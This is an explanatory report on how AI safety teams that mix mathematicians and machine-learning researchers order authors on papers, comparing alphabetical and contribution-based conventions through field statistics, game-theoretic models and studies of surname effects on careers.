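# Alphabetical and contribution-based author order in AI safety teams that mix theorists and empirical researchers

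## How mathematicians and machine-learning researchers order authors

Mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists usually list a paper's authors alphabetically by surname, while machine-learning researchers, like most other scientists, usually order them by how much each person contributed. AI safety teams hire from both groups, and both groups read their papers.

Suppose a team of theorists and empirical researchers publishes a paper by Adams, Chen and Young, three invented names. A theorist will see alphabetical order and infer nothing about who did what, while a machine-learning researcher will probably take Adams for the lead author, Young for the supervisor and Chen for someone who helped. Both readings are correct by the conventions of the reader's own field, and neither reader can tell from the title page which convention applies unless the authors add a note.

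Matthias Weber, who wrote a 2018 review of the evidence on alphabetical listing, believes this misreading is common. In an interview for Scholastica's *Should Academia Abandon Alphabetical Author Lists*, he said that scholars in fields that order authors by contribution often do not know that a few fields alphabetize. The American Mathematical Society (AMS) has made the same complaint, adding that the misunderstanding sometimes hurts young mathematicians.

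AI safety teams include both mathematicians and machine-learning researchers because the work involves proofs as well as training models and running experiments on them. A proof might show, for example, that a procedure for overseeing an AI system would catch a dishonest one under stated assumptions. A team that designs such a procedure on paper and then wants to test it on a real model needs both kinds of researcher.

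### The two conventions

Alphabetical order lists authors by surname, so position doesn't show who did what. The American Mathematical Society defends the practice by arguing that nobody can divide joint ideas among the people who had them. In *Every Author as First Author*, the computer scientists Demaine and Demaine say the practice is common in economics, mathematics and theoretical computer science. They call the resulting order "algorithmic and thus meaningless" and consider that a merit. Their paper with the most authors lists 15 people alphabetically.

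Contribution order runs from the largest contribution to the smallest, except that the supervisor often comes last, which can be a prestigious position. Solen, Willett and McNutt (2026) explain the order of their own names in *Considering Contribution Statements in Visualization and HCI Research*. Solen, who analyzed the data and wrote large parts of the text, is listed first. McNutt developed, ran and funded the study and also wrote large parts of the text, but is listed last as the project's principal investigator (the senior researcher responsible for it). A reader who assumed the names were in descending order of contribution would greatly underestimate McNutt's role.

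Computer science uses both conventions. *The misleading narrative of the canonical faculty productivity trajectory* (2016), a study of publishing careers, had to identify and discard alphabetical papers before interpreting first and last author positions. It found that alphabetical lists were widespread and significantly more frequent than expected by chance in 630 of 5,622 journals and conferences (11.2%). This is a share of venues, so it doesn't directly estimate the share of papers.

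A team may also combine the two conventions by listing its lead author first and alphabetizing the rest, with or without its supervisor in last place. The order of the alphabetized names then doesn't indicate how much each person contributed.

### Marks and statements

An equal-contribution mark is a symbol, usually an asterisk, used with a footnote to show that the marked authors contributed equally, whatever their position in the list. Marked authors at the front are joint first authors (or "co-first" authors), who share the lead role. Those at the end are joint senior authors, who share the supervising role. Teams must still decide whose name comes first, which Solen and colleagues note can be politically difficult.

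The best large count of equal-contribution marks comes from biomedicine. Xu (2026), in *Trends in Equal-Contribution Authorship*, collected 479,274 marked papers from 2010 to 2024 and found that the yearly number rose sharply after 2017, reaching 94,690 in 2024. The mark covers two people in 73% of the papers and three in another 17%. Marked names cluster at the front of the author list, with a smaller cluster near the end, so the marks mainly indicate joint first authorship and less often joint senior authorship. Xu acknowledges that some of the growth may come from journals recording the marks more carefully in their data. It is unclear how far these findings apply to machine learning.

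A contribution statement is a passage in a paper that describes what each author did. Many journals use a fixed vocabulary called CRediT, which divides research into 14 roles, such as software, supervision and writing the original draft. Solen and colleagues cite a count in which about 850,000 publications from 2024, or 22.5% of those with available full text, used CRediT roles.

The contribution statement in *Alphabetic order of authors in scholarly publications* (Fernandes and Cortez, 2020) credits Fernandes with the conception, the software and the first draft, and Cortez with a share of the methodology, analysis and visualization. A careful reader could have guessed some of this from the order of the names, which is not alphabetical. If the two men had swapped roles, Cortez would have come first, and readers could not have told from the names whether the order was alphabetical or based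 on contribution.

### What a citation keeps

Other researchers usually shorten a paper's author list when they cite it. The formatting instructions of the International Conference on Machine Learning, ICML (2025), are typical. A citation in the text names both authors if a paper has two, but if it has three or more, the citation may name only the first, followed by "et al." ("and others"). Our invented paper becomes "Adams et al.", and Chen and Young are named only in the reference list, where the entry is filed under A.

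When a citation is shortened to one name, it keeps the person who did the most if the paper lists authors by contribution, or the person whose surname comes first if the list is alphabetical. Alphabetical order is therefore one source of the surname effect, an advantage in credit or career from having a surname early in the alphabet.

Shortened author lists drop equal-contribution marks, and full lists can omit them too. According to the blog post *all co-first authors are equal but some are more equal than others* (2019), some journals displayed joint first authorship on their own websites, but Google Scholar and My Bibliography, a publication-list tool from the US National Center for Biotechnology Information, did not. A joint first author listed second therefore appeared there as an ordinary second author.

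### How often mathematicians alphabetize

*The Culture of Research and Scholarship in Mathematics* (2004), an AMS statement, draws on journal articles with at least one author based in the United States. Nearly half had more than one author, and more than 75% of these joint papers listed their authors alphabetically. In pure mathematics, the figure was over 90%. For the statement's 2015 revision, AMS staff analyzed MathSciNet, the society's database of mathematical publications, and reported that almost 60% of joint papers from 2009–2013 listed their authors alphabetically.

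The earlier figure of 75% and the later figure of 60% come from samples that are not comparable. The earlier sample required an author in the United States, and the AMS mentions no such condition for the later one. Teams had also grown. Between 1999–2003 and 2009–2013, the number of two-author papers rose by about half, three-author papers doubled, and papers with four or more authors tripled.

Some author lists are alphabetical by chance, especially on small teams. Two names ordered by contribution will be alphabetical half the time. For three names the chance is one in six, and for n names it is 1/n!. The AMS does not mention correcting for this in either statement, and the correction can be large. If 60% of joint papers were alphabetical and every one had two authors, only a fifth of teams would have chosen alphabetical order deliberately, compared with about half if every paper had three.

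Waltman (2012), in *An empirical analysis of the use of alphabetical authorship in scientific publishing*, built this correction into a measurement covering all of science. He assumed that a team either chooses alphabetical order or uses some other criterion that has nothing to do with surnames. For each paper he then computed

(a − 1/n!) / (1 − 1/n!)

where a is 1 if the list is alphabetical and 0 if it is not, and averaged the results. An alphabetical list always scores 1. A non-alphabetical list scores −1 with two authors, −1/5 with three and −1/23 with four, which is just enough to cancel the accidents. Take 100 two-author papers of which 80 are alphabetical. The average is (80 − 20)/100, or 60%. That is the right answer, since 60 deliberate lists plus half of the remaining 40 make 80.

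Waltman applied this to 19.6 million papers with at least two authors, published from 1981 to 2011 and indexed in the Web of Science. The raw share of alphabetical lists fell from 32.2% to 15.9% over the period, and the intentional share fell from 8.9% to 3.7%. By 2011, deliberate alphabetical order was rare in science as a whole, and more than three quarters of alphabetical lists were accidental. Waltman's assumption fails for hybrid lists, in which a lead author is followed by the others in alphabetical order, because these lists are fully alphabetical more often than 1/n! of the time. He notes that his estimates may therefore be somewhat too high.

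The fields differ enormously. These are Waltman's figures for 2007–2011 in the categories closest to the theorists on a safety team:

| Web of Science category | Mean authors per paper | Alphabetical | Intentionally alphabetical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2.4 | 83.3% | 73.3% |
| Mathematics, applied | 2.6 | 63.4% | 46.2% |
| Statistics and probability | 2.7 | 55.8% | 35.2% |
| Computer science, theory and methods | 3.2 | 48.6% | 32.6% |

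The AMS's figure of "almost 60%" is much closer to the applied row than to the pure one, perhaps because MathSciNet covers a lot of applied work. The computer science row combines theory with methods, so the rate among people who mainly prove theorems could well be higher. Artificial intelligence has its own Web of Science category, which is not among the 25 where Waltman found an intentional share of 15% or more.

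Newer figures exist, though none comes from a survey on the scale of Waltman's. Fernandes and Cortez applied his estimation method to journal articles from 2018 to 2020 and got 94% for mathematics and 2% for computer science. Both samples are narrow. The mathematics papers come from 11 of the field's most prestigious journals, so the 94% doesn't show a rise from Waltman's 73%. The computer science papers come from three journals, two of them devoted to machine learning and neural networks. That sample represents computer science poorly but is fairly useful for this report, although it leaves out conferences, where machine-learning researchers publish much of their most important work.

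Alphabetical order seems to be declining among larger mathematics teams. The blog post *Order and disorder* uses Dimensions, another publication database, to track papers with five or more authors from 2010 to 2024. A little over 10% of such papers in mathematics are alphabetical, and the share has been falling. Chance would produce less than 1%, so most of these alphabetical lists must be deliberate. In the elite journals that Fernandes and Cortez studied, by contrast, all the five-author papers were alphabetical. The convention looks secure at the top of pure mathematics but much weaker in big teams, which is also where mathematics most resembles laboratory science.

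### Machine-learning practice

The large machine-learning conferences build contribution order into their templates but don't regulate it much. In its formatting instructions, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, NeurIPS (2026), tells authors to list the lead author's name first on accepted papers. The instructions do not define "lead author" or specify who goes last, so supervisors are listed last by custom. Read literally, the rule does not allow for a paper without a lead author, although many theorists think an ordinary joint paper has none.

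ICML gives no such rule, but its instructions tell authors who want to "highlight equal contribution by multiple first authors" to put an asterisk after each of those names and "Equal contribution" in a footnote. The phrase "first authors" implies that being listed first means something. The team still decides the order, and it can do so late. AISTATS, a conference on artificial intelligence and statistics, let teams whose papers were accepted in 2026 change the order of their names in the final version, though they could not add anyone.

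On average, an author's position in the list tends to reflect how much they contributed to the writing. *Writing Patterns Reveal a Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams* (2025) estimates who wrote what in 411,808 papers from 1991 to 2023, each with up to eight authors, using the LaTeX macros that individual authors define as shorthand. First authors contributed significantly more than their co-authors, and contributions declined down the list, except that in large teams last authors contributed more than those in the middle. Machine-learning readers would expect this pattern. However, the method does not measure work on experiments, code or supervision, and averages over many papers do not show who did what on any one of them.

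The figures above give a rough estimate of how often each reader of Adams, Chen and Young is right. If 73% of mathematics teams alphabetize on purpose, as Waltman found, regardless of team size, and the rest land in alphabetical order by chance one time in six, then about 94% of alphabetical three-author lists in mathematics are deliberate. The theorist is therefore nearly always right to see no ranking. With the 2% from Fernandes and Cortez's computer science sample, only about 11% are deliberate, so the machine-learning researcher is usually right to see one. A paper from a mixed safety team belongs to neither population, so its readers cannot safely apply either estimate.

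## The case for alphabetical order

Defenders of alphabetical order usually point to how mathematicians work together. One person suggests a lemma, another finds a counterexample, and the repaired lemma leads both of them to a better theorem. The American Mathematical Society says that asking who contributed which idea is "often meaningless" in such cases, because the ideas grow out of discussion among all the partners. It adds that mathematicians seldom have the separate roles that laboratory scientists have, and that naming a "senior" researcher might show the partners' relative status but not the merit of their contributions. If nobody can rank the contributions, listing authors by contribution will mislead readers.

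This argument suits pure theory papers, such as those that the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit working on the theory of AI alignment, has published in alphabetical order. It suits mixed safety teams less well. When one person proves a theorem and another trains the models that test it, everyone on the team usually knows who did what. They may still be unable to say who did more, since there is no obvious way to weigh a proof against a set of experiments. The AMS allows that traditions "may blend together" in areas of mathematics close to large-team science.

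### Bernstein's policy

In *Authorship policies*, the mathematician and cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein objects to using name order to show that one author was responsible for an exceptionally important part of a joint paper. He accepts that this is sometimes clearly the case, but calls name order a "low-bandwidth, noisy, superficial, error-prone method" of saying so. Three names have only six possible orders, and "Chen, Adams, Young" looks the same whether Chen did 40% of the work or 90%, and whether Chen wrote the proofs or the code. Bernstein would rather have the team describe an exceptional contribution in words, in the paper or elsewhere, and he expects senior authors to report what junior authors did in detailed recommendation letters.

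His other rules address predictable problems. He has begun adding a first-page footnote saying that the order is alphabetical. He cites every author of every paper by name, even on slides, and requires his coauthors to do the same. He forbids honorary authorship, which matters more under alphabetical order because readers can't identify a token author by position. He makes an exception to alphabetical order for coauthors who show him, at the start of a collaboration, that they have published a policy of listing authors by contribution. They must do this at the start so that no one can pick the more flattering convention once the work is done.

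When a team alphabetizes only some of its papers, readers have to guess whether an alphabetical byline reflects contribution, unless a footnote explains the order. *Author Order and Research Quality* (Joseph, Laband and Patil, 2005) describes a model of this problem by Engers and colleagues (1999). In the model, readers take "Young and Adams" to mean that Young did more. "Adams and Young" could mean either that Adams did more or that the authors followed the alphabet, so readers give Adams a little extra credit.

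### A model of who works with whom

Alphabetical order might also lead to better research, even if everyone could measure contributions exactly. *The Authorship Dilemma* (Ackerman and Brânzei, 2012) argues this with a game in which researchers choose whether to work alone or in pairs. In its simplest version, each researcher has a fixed amount of effort for a single project. A project with total effort w earns a reward of w^d, where d > 1, so doubling the effort more than doubles the reward.

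On a joint paper, the first author receives a share φ of the reward and the second author receives 1 − φ. φ depends on what the whole field assumes about first authors, so a pair cannot adjust it for their own paper. Under alphabetical order, φ = 1/2. Under contribution order, φ can be any larger value, the author who put in more effort is listed first, and a fixed rule breaks ties. Researchers refuse a partnership that leaves them worse off than working alone, and two researchers will leave their current arrangements if both would gain by working together.

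Suppose that d = 2, that strong researchers have effort 1, and that weaker ones have effort 0.5. Alone, a strong researcher earns 1² = 1 and a weaker one earns 0.5² = 0.25. Pairs earn the following:

| Pair | Reward for the paper | Each author at φ = 0.5 | First and second author at φ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two strong | 2² = 4 | 2 | 3.2 and 0.8 |
| Strong and weaker | 1.5² = 2.25 | 1.125 | 1.8 and 0.45 |
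| Two weaker | 1² = 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 and 0.2 |

Under alphabetical order, strong researchers prefer to work with each other, because each gets 2 with a strong partner and only 1.125 with a weaker one. Under contribution order with φ = 0.8, the strong researcher who would be listed second gets only 0.8 from that collaboration, less than the 1 available alone, and refuses. A strong and a weaker researcher still both gain from working together, since the strong one gets 1.8 instead of 1 and the weaker one gets 0.45 instead of 0.25. If there are two researchers of each kind, alphabetical order produces one paper worth 4 and one worth 1. Contribution order produces two papers worth 2.25 each, so the hardest paper goes unwritten and total output falls from 5 to 4.5.

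Suppose the two strong researchers are a theorist and an experimenter on a safety team. They would contribute equally to a paper with both proofs and experiments, but at φ = 0.8 one of them would do half the work for a fifth of the credit. That person would do better writing a smaller paper alone. Alphabetical order gives each of them 2, so they write the joint paper.

How far this applies to real teams depends heavily on φ, the share of credit readers give the first of two authors. With these numbers, two strong researchers prefer each other at any φ below 0.64. Between 0.64 and 0.75, the one listed second would rather lead a paper with a weaker partner, and above 0.75 would even rather work alone. The argument therefore applies only if readers give the first author nearly two thirds of the credit or more and the team can't correct them, for example with an equal-contribution mark, which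 the model leaves out.

The model also treats effort as interchangeable, and Ackerman and Brânzei leave differing skills to future work. This is a serious gap for mixed teams. An experimenter who could not prove the theorem alone may have no solo project worth 1, so might accept 0.8 and resent it. Contribution order would then be unfair to the experimenter, but the paper would still be written.

Researchers who expect to work together again can also use what Ackerman and Brânzei call rotation. Two equals write two papers and take turns being first author. At φ = 0.8, each earns 3.2 from one paper and 0.8 from the other, which averages to 2 per paper, the same as under alphabetical order. Neither has a reason to cheat, because the other would respond by dropping the remaining paper. But rotation works only in lasting partnerships, and the order of names on each paper doesn't reflect who did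 more.

Contribution order can also prevent researchers from settling on partners. Ackerman and Brânzei give an example with three researchers of effort 1, 1.8 and 2.6, again with d = 2 and φ = 0.8. If the two strongest work together, the middle one gets 3.87 as second author but would get 6.27 by leading a paper with the weakest. Once that pair forms, the strongest is alone and can lure the weakest away, because the weakest would get 2.59 instead of 1.57. The middle researcher, left alone with 3.24, then returns to the strongest for 3.87, and the cycle repeats forever. Under alphabetical order, a stable arrangement always exists, and one can find it by repeatedly pairing the two strongest people left, provided both gain from it.

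Contribution order has some advantages in the same model. When researchers have several projects and can add small amounts of help to other people's, a high enough φ leads to twice as many completed projects and twice as many collaborators as alphabetical order. A strong researcher is willing to take on a minor helper who accepts a minor share of the credit, but under alphabetical order that helper would get half. A field that wants many papers and wide networks, or a laboratory that trains many students, might reasonably prefer contribution order.

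### Free riding

Ackerman and Brânzei answer the objection that alphabetical order rewards people who do little by arguing that any fixed division of credit gives someone too much. They measure the excess with a free-riding index, which is an author's share of the credit minus that author's share of the work. In the example, a weaker researcher does a third of the work on a paper with a strong one. Alphabetical order gives the weaker researcher half the credit, for an index of 1/2 − 1/3, or about 17%. If the strong author instead gets 80% of the credit (φ = 0.8) for two thirds of the work, the excess goes to the strong author and the index is about 13%.

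Ackerman and Brânzei prove that the worst-case index is higher under contribution order than under alphabetical order for every d above 1. When d = 2, the worst case under alphabetical order is the weakest partner a strong researcher will accept. The strong researcher agrees only if half of (1 + λ)² is at least 1, where λ is the partner's effort, so λ must be at least 0.414. A partner at this limit does 29% of the work for 50% of the credit, and the index is about 21%. Under contribution order, the worst case is two equal researchers. The second author will accept any φ up to 0.75, and at that limit the first author gets 75% of the credit for 50% of the work, so the index is 25%.

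This result is weaker than it sounds because it compares alphabetical order with the most lopsided contribution order that equals would accept. A milder contribution order, with φ = 0.6, does better than either, with a worst case of about 17% by the same calculation. The theorem shows that contribution order doesn't eliminate free riding, but it doesn't show that alphabetical order has less of it in general.

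The simple version of the game also doesn't cover the free riding people usually complain about, where someone joins a project and then slacks off. Each researcher's effort is fixed in advance, and the only choice is whom to work with. The model by Engers and colleagues does let authors decide how hard to work, but according to Joseph and colleagues, it implies that compulsory contribution order would raise the quality of research, because authors would work harder to be listed first.

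### The citation gap

Ackerman and Brânzei support their argument with figures from economics, another field where most teams alphabetize. Laband and Tollison's *Alphabetized coauthorship* (2006) compared the citations of alphabetical and non-alphabetical papers. In the *American Economic Review*, alphabetical papers averaged 50.16 citations in the five years after publication, 65% more than the 30.38 for other papers. In a journal of agricultural economics, the gap was only 14.7%. Alphabetical papers with more than two authors showed no advantage.

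The gap doesn't show that alphabetizing a paper makes it better, because it could arise even if author order had no effect on quality. Joseph and colleagues, who include Laband, show this with a simulation in which both authors work hard but how much each contributes is partly luck. The two are listed alphabetically if their contributions are nearly equal and by contribution otherwise. A demanding journal accepts a paper mostly when both authors have contributed a lot, and two large contributions tend to be close together. The best papers therefore tend to be alphabetical because their authors contributed about equally. Joseph and colleagues also found that 92.6% of two-author papers in three leading economics journals were alphabetical, compared with 78.3% in three lesser ones, which fits this explanation.

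The gap also largely disappears in a bigger sample. Wohlrabe and Bornmann (2022), in *Alphabetized co-authorship in economics reconsidered*, examined 125,559 joint papers from 307 economics journals and found no statistically significant link between alphabetical order and citations. In one regression that adjusted for journal, year and length, two-author papers in alphabetical order had 0.06 more citations. The 2022 study did find some evidence of a link for two-author papers in the highest-impact journals, where Laband and Tollison had found their largest gap. Wohlrabe and Bornmann warn that their method can't establish causes either. On this evidence, alphabetical order seems to do little harm to citations, but only the model supports the claim that it improves research.

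### How theorists judge individuals

When author lists are alphabetical, hiring committees need another way to find out what each candidate did. Recommendation letters traditionally serve this purpose, and Bernstein's policy relies on them. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow is less confident in them. In *How Will We Judge?* (2026), he writes that alphabetical lists already made individual roles hard to work out, and that letter writers in computer science tend to be as positive as they can be without lying, so readers have to infer from the praise what the writer really thinks. Many letters now also seem AI-generated to him. Letters reach only the people who ask for them, so someone at an AI company who looks through a theorist's publication list can't tell from the author names who did what.

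Hiring committees can also read the papers. When Fortnow was a department chair, he asked each candidate to upload one, though he isn't sure that someone always read it. Huiberts reports in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that every hiring committee she has sat on asked for three, although only one or two of the jobs she applied for did.

A group of theory faculty has proposed something similar, in a statement that Fortnow recommends. Committees would consider any number of a candidate's works from before July 2026, but at most three later ones, chosen by the candidate. They would also test more thoroughly whether the candidate understands those works, perhaps through a "chalk talk" at the blackboard. The proposal is a response to AI making papers much easier to produce, rather than a rule about author order. It would still help with alphabetical papers, since a committee can learn far more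 about a candidate from questions at a blackboard than from a place in a list. Such questions can't fully settle who had the idea, because a coauthor can learn to explain someone else's proof.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted rules for 2027 with a similar motive. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the program committee says that AI lets people write papers on important problems without understanding them. STOC therefore allows each person to appear on at most five submissions and requires a 20- to 30-minute video for every paper, in which an author explains it. Under the *Author Video Instructions*, the speaker must be visible, and reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

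These rules don't concern author order either, and they reveal less about individuals than a chalk talk would. One author can present for the whole team, so the video doesn't show what the others understand. The limit of five does give authorship a greater downside, since a minor coauthor uses up a place just as a major one does. *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (Computational Complexity, 2026) raises the concern that the limit could hurt students whose advisors are very active.

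In its *Call for Papers*, STOC asks authors to avoid "et al." and mention all surnames equally or, for a long list, to cite the paper by a label built from the authors' initials. This is close to Bernstein's rule, and it removes one source of the surname effect. But it applies only to papers submitted to STOC, so a machine-learning paper that follows ICML's instructions can still cite the same three theorists as "Adams et al."

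## The case for contribution order and equal-contribution marks

Supporters of contribution order argue that readers will guess who led a paper whether or not the authors tell them. If the order of the names doesn't reflect contribution, readers may treat it as a ranking anyway, or give most of the credit to the most famous author. The blogger betaveros was listed first of seven authors on a 2022 cryptography paper despite being "far from the main contributor". A machine-learning recruiter who looked up that paper would probably assume that betaveros led the work. Contribution order shows readers who contributed most, and a team whose members did equal work can add an equal-contribution mark.

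Weber warns that outsiders may give extra credit to whoever comes first in an alphabetical list. He also thinks the growth of interdisciplinary work strengthens the case for a single convention across science.

### Surnames and careers

If readers give early names more credit, people with early surnames should do better in fields that alphabetize and no better elsewhere. Einav and Yariv (2006), in *What's in a Surname?*, tested this by comparing faculty in the top 35 US economics departments with faculty in the top 35 psychology departments, because psychologists don't normally alphabetize. Economists with earlier initials were significantly more likely to have tenure at a top-ten department and to be fellows of the Econometric Society. In psychology, they found no relationship between surname and tenure. Surnames vary with nationality, and careers might too, but the economics result held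 after they controlled for country of origin, ethnicity, religion and department.

The estimated effect is large. An economics blog post, *I should have changed my name to Aaron A. Aardvark* (2017), quotes Einav and Yariv's estimate that in the top five departments, each letter closer to A raised the probability of tenure by about 1 percent. Weber puts the gap in tenure probability between A and Z at top-ten departments at about 26 percentage points, or roughly one point per letter. Few colleagues are that far apart in the alphabet; Chen and Miller, for example, would differ by about 10 points.

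The same blog post summarizes two other studies. Efthyvoulou compared 17 top US economics departments with 51 lower-ranked ones and found that, among full professors, having a surname that starts with A instead of Z raised the probability of working at a top department by just over 20%. The effect was not significant when he included all ranks. Van Praag and van Praag studied authors in eleven leading economics journals and estimated that an author whose surname starts with A publishes 0.16 more articles a year than one whose surname starts with Z.

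Economists also seem to change how they collaborate in response to alphabetical order. Einav and Yariv found that those with late surnames were less likely to join projects with more than three authors and more likely to depart from alphabetical order. *Endogenous selection into single and coauthorships by surname initials* (2015) compares economics with management, which doesn't alphabetize. In economics, authors with later surnames had relatively well-cited solo papers and relatively poorly cited joint ones, as we would expect if good researchers with late surnames saved their best ideas for solo papers. Weber's *The effects of listing authors in alphabetical order* (2018) concludes that the evidence is convincing both for the surname effect and for researchers responding to it.

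The evidence is less convincing outside the top of economics. Einav and Yariv's tenure effect fades as they add lower-ranked departments. Yuret (2016), in *Does alphabetization significantly affect academic careers?*, examined full professors in nine fields and found that early surnames were no more common in alphabetical fields than in others, or at top departments than at lower-ranked ones. His sample covered about 9,000 professors at 48 leading US universities, according to Times Higher Education's *End-of-alphabet surnames 'do not harm careers'* (2016). He attributed the differences he did find mainly to nationality, such as the number of Russians in physics departments.

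*A Longitudinal Analysis of the Effect of Alphabetization on Academic Careers* (Yuret, 2019), a larger study, followed 19,353 faculty members through a century of course catalogs. Economists with surnames early in the alphabet were more likely to become full professors, but the difference was not statistically significant, and there was no such advantage among mathematicians.

The result for mathematicians is the most relevant to a safety team's theorists. It suggests that alphabetical order does little damage to a career when the people judging it understand the convention. But mathematicians who apply for professorships are judged mostly by other mathematicians. A theorist who applies to an AI company may be judged by people who read every author list as a ranking, and none of these career studies tests that case.

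### How a convention becomes established

*The evolution of scientific credit*, by the philosophers Handfield and Zollman (2026), models how a field could end up without contribution order even if that order is more informative. The paper appeared as a preprint in July 2025 and in *Royal Society Open Science* in January 2026.

In the model, two researchers must agree on a convention before they know who will contribute more. Handfield and Zollman call them Junior and Senior and mostly compare contribution order with a rule that always puts Junior first. They note that the mathematics is the same for alphabetical order, so the two could be Adams and Young. Each proposes either alphabetical or contribution order. The collaboration fails only if Adams insists on alphabetical order and Young insists on contribution order. If Adams proposes contribution order and Young proposes alphabetical order,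 they toss a coin.

Readers then divide the credit according to what they expect each author to have done, given the order of the names and the convention in use. If readers did this perfectly, Adams and Young would each expect the same credit under either convention. Handfield and Zollman therefore add a parameter for first-author bias, ε, the probability that readers mistakenly give all the credit to the first author. They take earlier research to suggest that even readers who know a list is alphabetical may unconsciously favor the earlier names.

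Suppose ε = 0.1 and readers expect equal contributions. Under alphabetical order, Adams gets 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 55% of the credit and Young gets 45%. Under contribution order, each comes first half the time, so each expects 50%. Adams therefore prefers alphabetical order and Young prefers contribution order, but both would rather accept the other's preferred order than lose the collaboration.

Handfield and Zollman model populations of such researchers in which more rewarding proposals spread over time. Both conventions are stable, because once nearly everyone follows one, nobody gains by proposing the other. The outcome depends on where the field starts and on who has more to lose from a failed collaboration. If the Youngs have more at stake, they adapt faster, and their safest proposal is alphabetical order, which is compatible with anything Adams proposes. The field then settles on the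 convention that Adams prefers. Biologists call this advantage for the slower-adapting side the Red King effect.

This explanation fits the custom of putting the senior author last much better than it fits alphabetical order. Senior researchers may well have more at stake than junior ones, but researchers whose surnames come late in the alphabet don't systematically have more at stake than those whose surnames come early. Handfield and Zollman accept this and say that alphabetical order probably arose from convenience or historical accident. They still find that both conventions are stable, so mathematicians could keep alphabetizing even if contribution order would serve them better. The model also assumes that readers know how a field orders its authors, but readers of a mixed team's paper often don't.

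### Which collaborations survive

Handfield and Zollman's second model takes the convention as given. Two researchers have done the work and know exactly how much each contributed. They can publish together, which makes the work more valuable. If either withdraws, each publishes a separate part and gets full credit for it. This model sets first-author bias to zero.

The supplement to the preprint *The Evolution of Scientific Credit* (Handfield and Zollman, 2025) illustrates the model with a distribution of contributions in which an equal split is the most likely outcome. If the joint paper is worth 15% more than the two separate ones, and readers credit each author with half under alphabetical order, each gets 0.5 × 1.15 = 0.575. Anyone who would contribute more than 57.5% does better alone and withdraws. Handfield and Zollman call this "main contributor resentment", but they use the term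 only as a label, because the researchers split up before any resentment could arise.

Under contribution order, the first author has done 69% of the work on average. Readers can't see the exact split, so they give every first author credit of 0.69 × 1.15 = 0.79 and every second author 0.31 × 1.15 = 0.36. A second author who did 45% of the work would get only 0.36 from the joint paper and so withdraws, which is called "second contributor resentment". Main contributor resentment still occurs, but only when the first author did more than 79% of the work.

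| Larger contributor's share of the work | Alphabetical order | Contribution order |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 57.5% | Joint paper | Second author withdraws |
| 57.5% to 64% | Main contributor withdraws | Second author withdraws |
| 64% to 79% | Main contributor withdraws | Joint paper |
| Over 79% | Main contributor withdraws | Main contributor withdraws |
| Pairs that publish together | 22% | 36% |

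Contribution order keeps more pairs together in this example, but they are different pairs. Alphabetical order keeps only those who contributed about equally, and contribution order keeps only those with a clear leader. (The abstract of Handfield and Zollman's paper blames both kinds of resentment on conventions that ignore contribution. In the model itself, the second kind arises only under contribution order.)

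Handfield and Zollman varied the expected contributions and the value of working together in their model, and contribution order did better in most cases. Alphabetical order did slightly better in some cases where readers expected one author to contribute far more than the other. They describe the model as "very preliminary" and want empirical evidence before anyone uses it to reform a field.

This is compatible with Ackerman and Brânzei's model, which favored alphabetical order because it let strong researchers work together on the hardest projects. Both models imply that contribution order discourages equals from working together. If readers give the first author 69% of the credit, as in the example above, the second of Ackerman and Brânzei's two strong researchers would rather lead a paper with a weaker partner. They also found that contribution order can produce more collaborations.

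The models lead to different conclusions mainly because they assign value to joint work differently. Ackerman and Brânzei assume that two strong researchers can produce something far more valuable than a strong and a weaker one can, so ending a partnership of equals loses a lot of value. Handfield and Zollman add the same bonus to every joint paper, whoever writes it, so the number of surviving partnerships matters most. A safety team with one hard problem that needs both a theorist and an experimenter is closer to the first case, while a large group with many small projects is closer to the second.

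Ackerman and Brânzei also assume that alphabetical order gives each author exactly half the credit. The surname studies give reason to doubt this, but a modest bias makes little difference to their example. With ε = 0.1, their two strong researchers would get 2.2 and 1.8 from a joint paper instead of 2 each, both well above the 1 each could get working alone.

Neither model covers disagreement about who did what. Handfield and Zollman define a contribution as the share of credit that fully informed readers would give, and they assume that both authors know it. But a theorist and an experimenter could each sincerely believe that they did 55% of a paper. In the example, they would still collaborate under alphabetical order, since each expects 0.575, but under contribution order they would have to argue about who comes first. Handfield and Zollman acknowledge that agreeing on contributions gets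 harder as teams grow, which favors conventions that ignore contribution.

### Equal-contribution marks

Both models study two authors and leave out equal-contribution marks. Handfield and Zollman say they omit the marks to keep the analysis simple. Adding them to the example makes contribution order look much better. If near-equal authors use a mark and readers believe it, each author gets 0.575, and those pairs also stay together. Readers then expect unmarked first authors to have done more than before, which shifts the range of unequal pairs that stay together. Overall, about 54% of pairs publish together, compared with 36% under contribution order without marks.

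That figure assumes that every reader sees the mark, but citations usually leave it out. In the example, someone who did exactly half the work but came second would stay only if about two thirds of readers saw the mark. Even readers who see it may remember only the first name, because of first-author bias.

If authors marked as equal contributors list their names alphabetically, the surname effect returns among them. If they negotiate the order, the result may depend on who raises the subject and who feels able to insist.

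One study suggests that such negotiations differ between men and women in machine learning. Make4all's *Understanding gender equity in author order assignment* reports interviews with 38 students and faculty members in machine learning and human-computer interaction at two institutions. The women reported raising author order earlier in a project than the men did. The researchers then analyzed papers published between 1996 and 2016 at three leading conferences in the two fields. Overall, the most junior author was more likely to come first and the most senior author last, but for women these effects disappeared or even reversed.

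The interviews are a small sample, and the conference data can't show why the pattern differed. Women may have contributed in different ways, or they may have received less favorable positions for the same work. The results also cover authors in general, not specifically those who contributed equally. But when contributions are equal, they can't be used to set the order, so there is more room for status and confidence to decide it.

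Handfield and Zollman's own paper shows that a reader may be unable to tell whether coauthors contributed equally. Their names are in alphabetical order, and a note says that they "may or may not be listed in alphabetical order". The contribution statement gives both men the same list of roles, which is consistent with either an equal split or a 60–40 one.

### Random order

Weber suggests that equal contributors put their names in random order and say so in a footnote. *I should have changed my name to Aaron A. Aardvark* notes that Debraj Ray and Arthur Robson have also argued for random order. A coin toss gives an author named Young the same chance of coming first as one named Adams, so over many papers neither gains from first-author bias. It also means they don't have to negotiate the order. For people who often work together, Weber suggests rotating the order from paper to paper.

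Like alphabetical order, random order hides who did more, so a main contributor has the same reason to withdraw. Weber therefore recommends it only for ties. Adams also has to give up an advantage to agree to it, and readers have to trust that the team didn't toss the coin again when it disliked the result.

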